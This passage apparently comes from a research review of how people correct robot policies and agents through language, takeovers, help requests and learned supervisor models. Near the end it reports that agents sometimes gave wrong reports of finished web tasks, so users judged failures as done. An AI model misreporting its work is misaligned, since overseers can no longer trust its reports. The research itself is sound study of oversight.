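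People with no background in computer science or robotics corrected a two-armed robot as it packed objects into a small bag, made trail mix and cleaned a plate. Their live corrections raised its success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and how much of it the robot had to complete. After training on the corrections, the robot had a success rate without help that was 15 to 45 points higher than at the start.

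Shi and colleagues also replaced the high-level policy with a fixed list of instructions, in effect an open-loop plan. Success fell by up to 30 points because the list stayed the same even when a grasp failed. Live corrections did only slightly better than the retrained policy and still left many failures. Most of those probably come from the low-level policy, which this kind of training doesn't change.

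*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses more basic phrases, such as "move arm forward". At each step, the model predicts a phrase from the image and the task, and then predicts an action from all three. Software generated over 2,500 training phrases from the robot's recorded movements, without human labelling. The same phrase can lead to different movements. "Move arm left" brings an oatmeal packet over a bowl in one task and fits a lid onto a jar in another.

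A person corrects the robot by typing a different phrase. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 episodes of such corrections for each of eight tasks and trained the model to predict the corrected phrases. Average success rose from 40% to 63%. For comparison, they collected 30 episodes per task in which a person took over from an older model, RT-2, by remote control. Training RT-2 on those takeovers lowered its success from 25% to 13%.

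This doesn't show that words are generally better training data than takeovers, because the two models were different and there was only one round of training. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the remote-controlled movements were too unlike the ones RT-2 already made. A corrected phrase avoids this problem, because the robot's own model still produces the movement. But the movements it produces aren't always good ones to copy. When RT-H trained on them as well as on the phrases, it gained only 9 points instead of 23.

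### Four kinds of failure

Both these systems need a policy trained to follow short commands. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) examined what a sentence can do for an ordinary VLA with frozen parameters. It first looked at how such models fail.

Two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which developers had trained on 40 simulated household tasks from the LIBERO collection, were tested on 90 other LIBERO tasks. One annotator watched the failures and sorted the failing instructions, 73 for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5, into four groups.

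| Failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image. |
| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Asked for the milk, the robot takes a can. |
| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | The robot reaches for the right object, but its grasp is too shallow. |
| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | The robot completes the first part of the task and abandons the second. |

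The correction method, CorrectVLA, is meant only for execution misalignment. It adds a small movement to what the policy already does, so it can push the gripper further down but cannot redirect it to the other bowl. More than 70% of the failing instructions need a correction it cannot make. This limit comes from the method, not from language, since a person can easily say which bowl they meant and a system that accepts new targets could use the answer.

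### From a sentence to a bias

After a failure, a person watches the run once and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts it into four items:

$$(z,\; -1,\; \text{more},\; [1.0, 2.0]).$$

The action dimension is $z$, the vertical axis, and −1 means downwards. "More" is the size, and the last item is the time window in seconds. Each size word corresponds to a range, as a share of the largest step the controller allows: 0.3 to 0.5 for "slightly", 0.5 to 0.8 for "more" and 0.8 to 1.0 for "much". The language model picks a value $w$ in the range, with the sign of the direction. The bias at time $t$ is then

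$$\delta_{t,z} = w\,\phi(t),$$

where $\phi$ rises from 0 at the start of the window to 1 and returns to 0 at the end. If $w$ is −0.6 and $\phi$ peaks halfway through, the bias is:

| Time (seconds) | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias on vertical movement | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |

The robot executes $a_t + \delta_t$, where $a_t$ is the policy's own action and $\delta_t$ is the bias. If the policy outputs a downward movement of 0.2 at 1.5 seconds, the arm receives 0.8. At ten actions a second, the bias adds up to three times the controller's largest step. After two seconds, the robot executes only the policy's action. A sentence can have several clauses, each with its own direction and time window, though most had one or two.

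### What the corrections repaired

In simulation, Kwon and colleagues replayed the corrections on failed rollouts. On the real arm, they moved the robot's base so that the policy's grasps missed, and then applied the corrections in every trial.

| Test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, the 40 training tasks | 93.1% | 96.3% (65 of 139 failures recovered) |
| Simulation, 90 other tasks | 27.1% | 34.4% (33 of 328 failures recovered) |
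| Real arm, same object, first condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Real arm, same object, second condition | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Real arm, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Real arm, folding a shirt | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Real arm, stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Kwon and colleagues wrote corrections for only four of the instructions in the other 90 tasks, so the 33 recoveries on those tasks are not as few as they look. The instructions in the misalignment group had 64 failures in total.

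The results on the real arm are more striking. Successes rose from 10 to 30, with three runs of ten trials in each condition. Each failing run got its own sentence, which took 40 to 80 seconds to write, so the improvement took more than one sentence but only a few minutes of a person's time. The shirt and box tasks failed, as expected from the four groups, because the policy completed at most one step and a small push couldn't get it through the rest.

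The simulated results are harder to interpret without a comparison with simply trying again. Each rollout includes some randomness, so a policy that normally succeeds 93% of the time might recover from some failures without help. Kwon and colleagues also did not test a constant offset. After someone moves the robot's base, every grasp may miss in a similar way, and a fixed adjustment at every step might correct the error equally well.

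They list further limits. One annotator did all the labelling, the authors wrote the corrections themselves, and there was no user study. They set the ranges for the size words by hand after a few trials, and didn't test how sensitive the results were to the time window. Someone who hasn't worked with the controller might be worse at judging "more" or "much".

### An open-loop correction on a closed-loop policy

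CorrectVLA uses both closed-loop and open-loop intervention. The person's sentence is a closed-loop intervention because its content depends on how the robot failed. When the software replays the same bias in later runs, the intervention is open-loop because its content and timing are fixed beforehand. The bias starts at one second whether the gripper is early, late or already in the right place. The underlying policy is closed-loop throughout and reacts to wherever the bias has moved the arm.

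Like a fixed plan, a fixed correction therefore works because the next run resembles the last. In one task, the robot got stuck at the top drawer in much the same way each time, and the correction recovered 9 of 10 failures. Recovery was lowest for closing the drawer, where the robot failed differently each time.

A fixed correction can also spoil runs that would have gone well. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without it, $\rho$ the share of those failures it repairs, and $\beta$ the share of successes it breaks. The change in the success rate is

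$$\Delta = p\rho - (1-p)\beta.$$

Kwon and colleagues measured this for a task in which the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. Of 50 runs, 41 succeeded without help. When they replayed the correction on all 50, it repaired 5 of the 9 failures but broke 8 of the 41 successes. That gives

$$\Delta = \frac{9}{50}\times\frac{5}{9} - \frac{41}{50}\times\frac{8}{41} = -\frac{3}{50}.$$

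Applying the correction to every run lowered success from 82% to 76%. Applying it only to the failures would have produced a reported rate of 92%. The simulated results in the table come from the second procedure, which requires knowing which runs will fail. That procedure could still be practical if the robot can reset the scene and try again, but not if the first attempt breaks the mug. The trials on the real arm don't have this problem because the correction ran every time.

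One way to avoid the breakages would be to apply the bias only when the robot is about to make the mistake. That would make the intervention closed-loop, so someone or something would have to recognise the mistake in time.

### Can a model write the sentence?

Kwon and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini videos of the failures and asked it to write corrections in the same four-part form. It had up to ten attempts at each failure and recovered none. They conclude that the correction is valuable because of the person's sense of how far the robot missed and when.

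The comparison used a small model with a simple prompt, and much stronger models now exist. Kwon and colleagues doubt that a stronger model would be enough. They cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and often understood the task but misjudged lift heights, approach angles or the timing of its corrections. But controlling a robot live differs from studying a video afterwards, so it is still unclear whether a current model could write these sentences.

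*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested ARCHITECT, a system that controls a robot by writing programs, on eight tasks with ten attempts each. Beforehand, an expert corrected the system in up to five practice runs, or a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead. Adding up the published success rates gives 65 successes in 80 attempts with the expert's corrections and 30 with the model's. The vision-language-action model π0.5, which received no corrections, succeeded 29 times.

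The expert's advantage varied a lot between tasks. Putting a banana on a plate worked in 8 of 10 attempts with either kind of correction. Putting an apple and then a slice of bread in a bowl worked in 8 attempts with the expert's corrections and in none with the model's. Chen and colleagues say a person can see at once when the gripper has released an object too high, which is hard to detect from camera images when the depth estimate is wrong. A person also knows things the images don't show, such as that a baseball slips if the gripper closes too fast.

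### Skills that outlast the session

CorrectVLA does not change the policy, so a person must give another sentence for each new task or change to the workspace. ARCHITECT saves corrections for later programs. Its language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes code that calls ready-made functions for finding objects, moving the arm and closing the gripper. When a run fails, the model rewrites the program using the person's sentence and a record of how the program ran. It also saves the correction as a skill, a short document that can contain a rule, example code and advice on when to use it. The model reads every saved skill before it writes its next program.

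One person told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf" and not to let go too early. From this, the model wrote a general skill for placing an object on a surface:

1. Move the object to roughly the right position above the surface.
2. Lower it by up to 25 centimetres, and stop when the contact force reaches about 5 newtons.
3. Open the gripper.
4. Move the arm away.

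The second step is closed-loop because when the arm stops depends on what it touches. If the shelf is five centimetres lower next time, the arm goes down five centimetres further. With a CorrectVLA bias tuned to the old shelf, the arm would stop too high unless the policy compensated. A program can express the "until" condition in the person's sentence, but a fixed bias can't.

In a study with six participants, Chen and colleagues tested whether skills carry over to a new task. In the first task, the robot had to stand a cup on a table, and in the second, a pasta box on a shelf. Participants who started the second task with an empty skill library had to correct the robot an average of 4.67 times per trial. With the skills from their own first session, the average fell to 0.83, and three of the six gave no corrections.

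The robot also tried the second task without human help. It failed for all six participants without the saved skills and succeeded for four with them. This is encouraging, but with so few people, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125. The two tasks were also similar by design, since both involve grasping something upright and setting it down gently.

The system stores advice only for problems that someone has corrected. If a poor grasp happens to work, nobody comments on it, and the library has no advice to use if that grasp later fails. The robot failed the second task for two of the three participants who gave only one correction in the first, and succeeded for all three who gave more. Attentive users who object early may therefore end up with a better robot than patient ones.

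Reading every skill before each program becomes impractical as the library grows. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, a system that files each correction under the action and objects involved and later retrieves only the entries that resemble the current step. A language model also groups related corrections from many people and rewrites them as more general advice and code. For example, several comments about opening particular doors can become one function that takes the handle's position and the door's size. Grouping also removes repeated or contradictory advice. On new tasks, MEMO succeeded more often than systems that only looked up relevant past feedback.

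Both systems store what the robot learns as text, like an agent that keeps notes in a file, and never change the language model's parameters. A person can read the text and delete a bad rule, which is hard to do with a retrained network.

### Corrections that activate when they apply

OopsieRecover, from November 2026, also keeps corrections outside the policy, but it works with a VLA. Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, ask the person for both a takeover and a sentence. Suppose a robot is about to knock a mug against a coffee machine. The person takes control, moves the mug clear and explains what was wrong. The system then builds a rule:

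1. A vision-language model identifies the objects that matter, here the mug and part of the machine, and the software tracks them as sets of points in space.
2. The model writes a formula that gives a high cost to the kind of movement the person corrected, and a condition for when the formula applies.
3. The software checks the formula against the recordings. The cost must be higher just before the takeover than while the person was in control.
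4. If the formula fails a check, the model revises it.

The result is what Bahety and colleagues call a gated cost:

$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\,C_{\text{task}}).$$

$C_{\text{gate}}$ is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{correction}}$ measures how badly the movement violates the correction, and $C_{\text{task}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the robot working towards its goal. In later runs, the software monitors the product of the gate and the correction term. When it exceeds a threshold, the frozen VLA proposes several action chunks, the software predicts where each would move the points, and the robot executes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

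CorrectVLA's bias starts at a set time, whereas this correction starts when something goes wrong with the mug. The correction is therefore closed-loop and can be used in a different kitchen, provided the software finds the mug and the machine there.

On a simulated task with a coffee mug, OopsieRecover reached 84% success in 25 new scenes after 8 corrections. A version of HG-DAgger that retrained the VLA on takeovers reached 28%. Bahety and colleagues say in one place that this version received the same number of corrections, and in another that it received three times as many. The gap is large either way, but methods that retrain a policy usually need far more data than this, so the test is little evidence of which method would do better with hundreds of corrections.

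Across three simulated tasks, with 5 to 8 corrections each, the retrained VLA improved in the same situations where people had corrected it, but not when the objects or the room changed. OopsieRecover improved in both cases. On a real arm, with 3 to 6 corrections per task, the robot using OopsieRecover completed an average of 61.0% of task stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The rate of completing whole tasks may be lower.

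The software also had an advantage in simulation because it used the simulator's own physics to predict the effect of each action chunk, which made its predictions far better than a real robot's could be. On the real arm it used a simpler model of how grasped objects move, which may partly explain the more modest results there.

In another test, Bahety and colleagues built a rule from a single correction about hitting a machine's steam handle, then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes. The rule activated and prevented a collision every time, though with only ten trials the true rate could still be as low as about 70%. The test also doesn't show how often the rule activates when nothing is wrong, which is the error that made CorrectVLA's microwave correction harmful. The system sets its threshold at the lowest score recorded in the moments before any takeover. If the recording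 starts before the mistake does, the threshold will be too low and the rule can activate unnecessarily.

The method can't represent contact forces or hidden properties such as weight, and it depends on the cameras finding the right objects. It also mostly chooses among actions the VLA proposes, so the rule can't save the mug if none of those actions would.

### Words or a hand on the controls

A takeover shows the robot what to do in one situation but often leaves the goal unclear. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who steers away from some traffic cones. The driver may want to avoid cones, change lanes or stay close to a puddle. The words "Stay far from the cones!" make the goal clear but leave the distance unspecified.

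QuickLAP combines the two. The car gives each feature of a drive, such as its distance from cones, a weight that represents how much the driver cares about it. After a correction, a language model estimates which features the sentence concerns and how much their weights should change. Under the paper's assumptions, the best estimate of the change in one weight is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\Delta\Phi + \mu/\sigma_L^2}{1/\sigma_P^2 + 1/\sigma_L^2}.$$

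$\Delta\Phi$ is how much the steering changed the feature, and $\mu$ is the change the sentence suggests. The variance $\sigma_L^2$ is small when the sentence is specific. The variance $\sigma_P^2$ is large for features the sentence is about and tiny for the rest, so the weights of those other features stay almost fixed.

Suppose the driver's swerve takes the car one unit further from both the cones and a puddle. With steering alone and $\sigma_P^2 = 1$, both weights rise by 1, and the car wrongly learns to avoid puddles. Adding the sentence about cones, with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma_L^2 = 0.25$, raises the weight for cones by (1 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 1.8. For the puddle, which the sentence doesn't mention, $\sigma_P^2$ might be 0.01, and the weight rises by only 0.01. In simulated driving and robot tasks, combining physical corrections with language reduced the error in the learned weights by more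 than 70% compared with physical corrections alone.

A robot can also take a sentence about a goal too literally or too broadly. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), can add laptops to the features it considers, widen that feature to all electronics, and drop features that no longer matter. It then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters. Most people would probably want the robot to include all electronics, but someone who asks for coffee next to their phone might not.

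Takeovers work better than words when the robot must move by an exact amount. A person with a joystick can lower the gripper by 1.5 centimetres without stating the distance, while "a little lower" could mean half a centimetre or three. Belkhale and colleagues found that a robot told to move left could overshoot the bowl, which made correcting it in words slower than remote control. But physical methods are not all equally precise. In a user study, *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), participants found that they could express every movement by guiding the arm by hand, but that a joystick was less convenient for exact orientation. CorrectVLA's success on the real arm suggests that rough words are often enough when the policy can finish the task once the arm is close.

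A takeover also marks when the problem occurred, with a slight delay because people take time to react. This timing can be evidence of what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses 3,585 physical corrections from 120 people to study how the timing of corrections can help a robot infer the intended goal.

A person who writes a corrective sentence after the run can replay the video and choose when the correction should apply. The correction for the microwave task lasted from 2.6 to 2.8 seconds into the run, too short for anyone to notice a problem and respond live. But a time chosen from one video may not suit the next run, and this was the correction that broke more runs than it repaired.

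## Agents that ask for help and models that speak for the supervisor

The person who wrote the microwave correction had to watch the robot fail first. Two lines of research try to make this unnecessary. In one, the robot detects that it is unsure and asks a person for help. In the other, a second model watches the robot and writes the instructions a supervisor might have given.

### Which bowl?

Much of the later work on asking builds on KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed for robots whose plans come from a language model. In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works like this:

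1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model treats these as a multiple-choice question and gives each option a probability.
3. The software discards every option whose probability is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold can't simply rely on the model's probabilities, because language models are often confident and wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from cases with known answers. Suppose developers collect 99 such calibration cases and want the right option to survive in 90% of new ones. They give each case a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number

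$$\lceil (99+1)\times 0.9\rceil = 90.$$

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. In a new situation, the probabilities might be 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 (leaving out the fifth option for simplicity). Two options remain, so the robot asks for help. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, only one option would remain and the robot would act without asking.

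If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right option is kept. This works however bad the model's probabilities are, but the robot asks for help more often with a worse model. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tests, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, and it met the target with both.

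The guarantee carries over to the robot's success only if the person always answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step. It also averages over the cases where the robot asks and those where it acts alone. Suppose the robot asks in 60 of 100 situations, and the right option is among those it keeps in all 60. In the other 40 it acts alone and makes 10 mistakes. The overall rate is 90%, but the robot is right only 75% of the time when it acts alone.

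The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 cases, the true rate will usually be between 83% and 95%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the target holds with 99% probability for the set they drew. Labelling the cases took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

In a longer task, the robot's earlier choices affect the situations it meets later, so the steps are not independent cases. KnowNo treats a whole run as one case and scores it by the lowest probability given to the right option at any step. When a real robot arm sorted food with a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of trials, versus 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, so somebody had to stay nearby almost all the time.

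### A new kitchen

The 90% figure no longer holds if new situations differ from the calibration cases. In a kitchen with unfamiliar bowls, the model might give the right option a probability below 0.15 much more often. The software would keep using the old threshold, and the robot might not ask for help any more often.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper, gives a theorem that limits how far the rate can fall, based on the size of the shift. The shift can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the distance between the old and new scores is 0.05, a 90% rate can fall to 85% at worst. Changes that leave the robot's errors much the same, such as starting further from obstacles, have little effect on the rate.

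Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the guarantees of ordinary conformal prediction "collapse" once conditions shift, and use a version that allows for a limited amount of change. The allowance has to be large enough, but *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) reports case studies in which the shift was larger than any allowance the method permits. Coverage missed the 90% target in nearly all of them, with either the ordinary version or the one that allows for change.

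### Needless questions

A VLA outputs movements instead of choosing from a list, and its mistakes often develop gradually. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, therefore trained small networks to recognise from a VLA's own uncertainty when it needed help. One network learned from labels on every step and another only from whether each run succeeded. Karli and colleagues compared them with conformal thresholds designed to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. These are the results for familiar conditions on a real arm:

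| Method | Steps needing help that it caught | Requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% |
| Network trained on step labels | 78% | 80% |
| Network trained on run outcomes | 19% | 85% |

The conformal threshold met its target, but about two in three requests were unnecessary. Its guarantee limits only missed requests. A person who keeps answering needless questions may stop reading them carefully, as Claude Code's testers did with permission requests.

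The network trained on step labels did much better here, but when objects were in new places and some were unfamiliar, it caught only 43% of the steps needing help. Its labels also depend on someone's judgement of whether each action made progress, and Modgil's three annotators disagreed a lot about a similar question.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for requesting help by whether whole tasks succeed. Their robot, R2-VLA, asks for help when a network predicts that the VLA's action would differ from an expert's by more than the threshold. Developers try several thresholds on complete calibration runs and count the failures. A threshold qualifies if a count that low would be unlikely when the true failure rate is above the limit. For example, with ten thresholds, 100 runs each, a 20% limit and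 a 5% overall chance of error, a threshold qualifies with at most nine failures. The developers then pick the qualifying threshold that leads to the fewest requests.

In simulation, with the VLA π0-FAST, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0% when the robot asked for help at 49% of decision points. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the moments well. Even with the expert making about half the decisions, 28% of the tasks failed. The expert was another trained policy, so the test doesn't show whether a person could keep up with so many requests.

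R2-VLA saves the expert's answers as examples for later runs. This changes how the robot behaves, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate the threshold with fresh runs after every update.

None of these thresholds takes into account how much a particular mistake would cost. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the value of information, meaning how much an answer would improve the decision that follows. In the simplest case, the robot should ask if

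$$(1-p)\,L > c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that its preferred option is right, $L$ is the cost of a mistake and $c$ is the cost of a question. If $p$ is 0.55 and a mistake takes a minute to put right, the answer saves 27 seconds on average, which justifies a ten-second question. If $p$ is 0.95, it saves only 3 seconds. But if the mistake would put a metal bowl in the microwave and cost an hour of repairs, a 5% doubt is worth 3 minutes. The rule needs honest probabilities, though, which language models often don't provide.

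### When a software agent should ask

With software agents, the value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point during the run. The table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for tasks that used a set of online tools:

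| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns too late what it was supposed to produce has already done much of the wrong work. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the data source stays useful until about halfway through the task. That conclusion seems too strong, since the result for agents that received the information at that point was 0.36, barely above the 0.33 for agents that never received it, and the groups of tasks were small.

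In 300 separate sessions, the agents could decide for themselves whether to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, starting about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These questions came much too late when the missing information was the goal.

Newer models don't reliably ask about the right things either. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users put the same 74 computer tasks in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the users' wording. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, but only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out.

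Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Completion with the users' wording fell only slightly, from 0.434 to 0.421. With the original wording, completion on tasks such as booking or sending something fell from 0.583 to 0.472, or from 21 to 17 of 36 tasks. That drop could be partly chance. The simulated users' answers also added conditions that weren't in the original task, so an agent could lose points for following them.

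Having the agent ask better questions would solve only part of this problem. In 60% of the runs that scored lower with a user's wording, the agent worked on what the user had asked for and still got something wrong. Only 17% lost points solely because of requirements the user never mentioned.

A test of asking has to count needless questions as well as missed ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides obstacles in each task, such as contradictory requirements, that the agent discovers only as it works. Its score is

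$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of questions that address a real obstacle and $R$ is the share of obstacles that the agent asks about. An agent that asks ten questions and finds three of four obstacles scores 0.43. One that asks two good questions and finds two obstacles scores 0.67. After reinforcement learning on a reward based on this score, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in other domains.

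*CLEAT* (2026) also trains agents to ask. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including those with complete instructions. Other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates, but their overall accuracy was quite different. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks for Gulati and colleagues' study, checks for more specific faults, such as repeating a question or asking about something the instructions already state.

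### A model that writes the instructions

In the second line of research, the robot doesn't ask anyone. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, trained a small vision-language model to do what the person does in *Yell At Your Robot*. Every few steps, it looks at the camera images and writes a new instruction for a frozen VLA. It learns in three stages:

1. Another model describes videos of the robot at work, and the steering model learns to write similar instructions.
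2. A language model rewrites each sequence of instructions in 16 ways. The robot tries them all, and the steering model trains on the sequence that improves success most.
3. A second network learns to predict, from the first camera image and the task, how much steering will help. The system steers only if the prediction is above a threshold, and otherwise leaves the original instruction in place.

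Conformal prediction sets the threshold in the third stage, this time using only calibration cases in which steering made things worse. With 99 such cases and a 10% limit, the threshold is the 90th smallest predicted improvement. The system then steers in at most about 10% of new cases of the same kind where steering would do harm.

| | Steered when it would hurt | Steered when it would help |
|---|---|---|
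| Simulation, before calibration | 38.9% | 70.2% |
| Simulation, after calibration | 9.3% | 67.8% |
| Real arm, before calibration | 61.1% | 100.0% |
| Real arm, after calibration | 2.2% | 99.6% |

In the environments used for training, the calibrated system improved the VLA's performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on the real arm. Across all 200 simulated combinations of scene and wording, success was 70.9% when the model always steered, 75.0% when it steered whenever it predicted no harm, and 76.0% after calibration. The published rates imply that calibration prevented harmful steering in about 13% of runs, but success rose by only one percentage point, so most of the steering it prevented would probably have done little damage.

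Jeong and colleagues also tested an open-loop version, which rewrites the instruction only once. It succeeded in 71.3% of runs, compared with 75.0% for the closed-loop version without calibration. In one demonstration, a person took a green cube back out of the correct basket. The VLA alone then put the cube in the wrong basket. When the steering model was used, it wrote a new instruction and the robot recovered.

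The system uses only the first image to decide whether to steer. If it decides not to and the robot gets into trouble halfway through, the steering model won't help. The calibration cases covered the same kinds of changed scenes and wordings as the tests, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on harm holds only for changes like those.

### "Hot plate" and "stove"

The steering model has to try so many phrasings because nobody can predict which ones a VLA will follow. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 always succeeded in simulation when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when it was "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" always worked and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. For an older model, π0, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" in the instruction raised success by 44 percentage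 points.

Watts and Cui searched for such pairs, so these are extreme examples. They compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5, and chance alone would produce about 21 significant differences, though not gaps this large. On tasks from the model's final round of training, 44% of the pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks. The model may have memorised certain phrases for familiar tasks and been largely insensitive to wording elsewhere.

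A human supervisor can give a clear correction and see the robot fail because of one noun. Watts and Cui therefore had a language model derive 10 to 20 rules from thousands of scored phrases, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". Before each run, another model rewrites the person's instruction to follow these rules.

On new tasks, the rules improved π0's success rate by 16% to 27% in relative terms. The starting rate was only about 25%, so this is a gain of four to six and a half percentage points. With π0.5, success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on familiar tasks and stayed the same on unfamiliar ones. Watts and Cui have not yet tested the rules on a real robot.

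### Can a model take the supervisor's place?

A model can look at every image without tiring, and it can learn which words work from far more trials than a person would sit through. For dangers visible in a single command, Anthropic's experiment favoured an automated check over a person's approval.

Running a steering model takes little human time, but training it can take a lot. Jeong and colleagues' search compared the rewritten instructions using 1,000 runs per task in simulation and 320 on the real arm, where someone has to put the objects back after each run. A CorrectVLA sentence takes about a minute to write, so the search makes sense mainly for a task the robot will repeat many times.

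The evidence is weaker for corrections that depend on how far or exactly when the arm should move, since none of the corrections the model wrote for CorrectVLA worked. Jeong and colleagues' model largely avoids having to specify distances, because an instruction such as "put the green block in the blue bin" leaves them to the VLA. UniIntervene++ avoids this by replacing most human takeovers with programmed routines and recorded paths.

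To time its interventions well, a model needs to estimate how reliable its own judgement is. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) tested models that predict what a person is about to do from the first moments of a movement. Models that ranked the likely actions better didn't necessarily have more reliable confidence. A supervisor model with this weakness could recognise most problems and still interrupt at the wrong moments. I would therefore trust a learned supervisor on tasks where developers have measured how often it interferes wrongly, and much less in a setting where it hasn't been tested, such as a new kitchen.

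If a model takes over the supervision, the person still sets the goal, decides what counts as success and chooses how much failure or harmful steering to accept. Someone also has to supply the calibration cases and notice when they are out of date. All of this happens before or after a run. While the robot is acting, the person is out of the loop unless they are watching or the robot asks for help.

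A robot that asks for help may be asking another agent rather than a person. Ren and colleagues allow the helper to be "any other supervisor agent", and Liu and colleagues used a trained policy in that role. The success guarantee then depends on the helper being right, and a helper trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the robot.

A person who only sets the goal also needs a reliable way to check the result. In Li and colleagues' tests, the simulated users judged 56% of failed action tasks to be done when the agent reported back, but only 27% after they saw what had changed on the website. In some of these failures, the agent had correctly stopped at the user's request, but in others its report was wrong.
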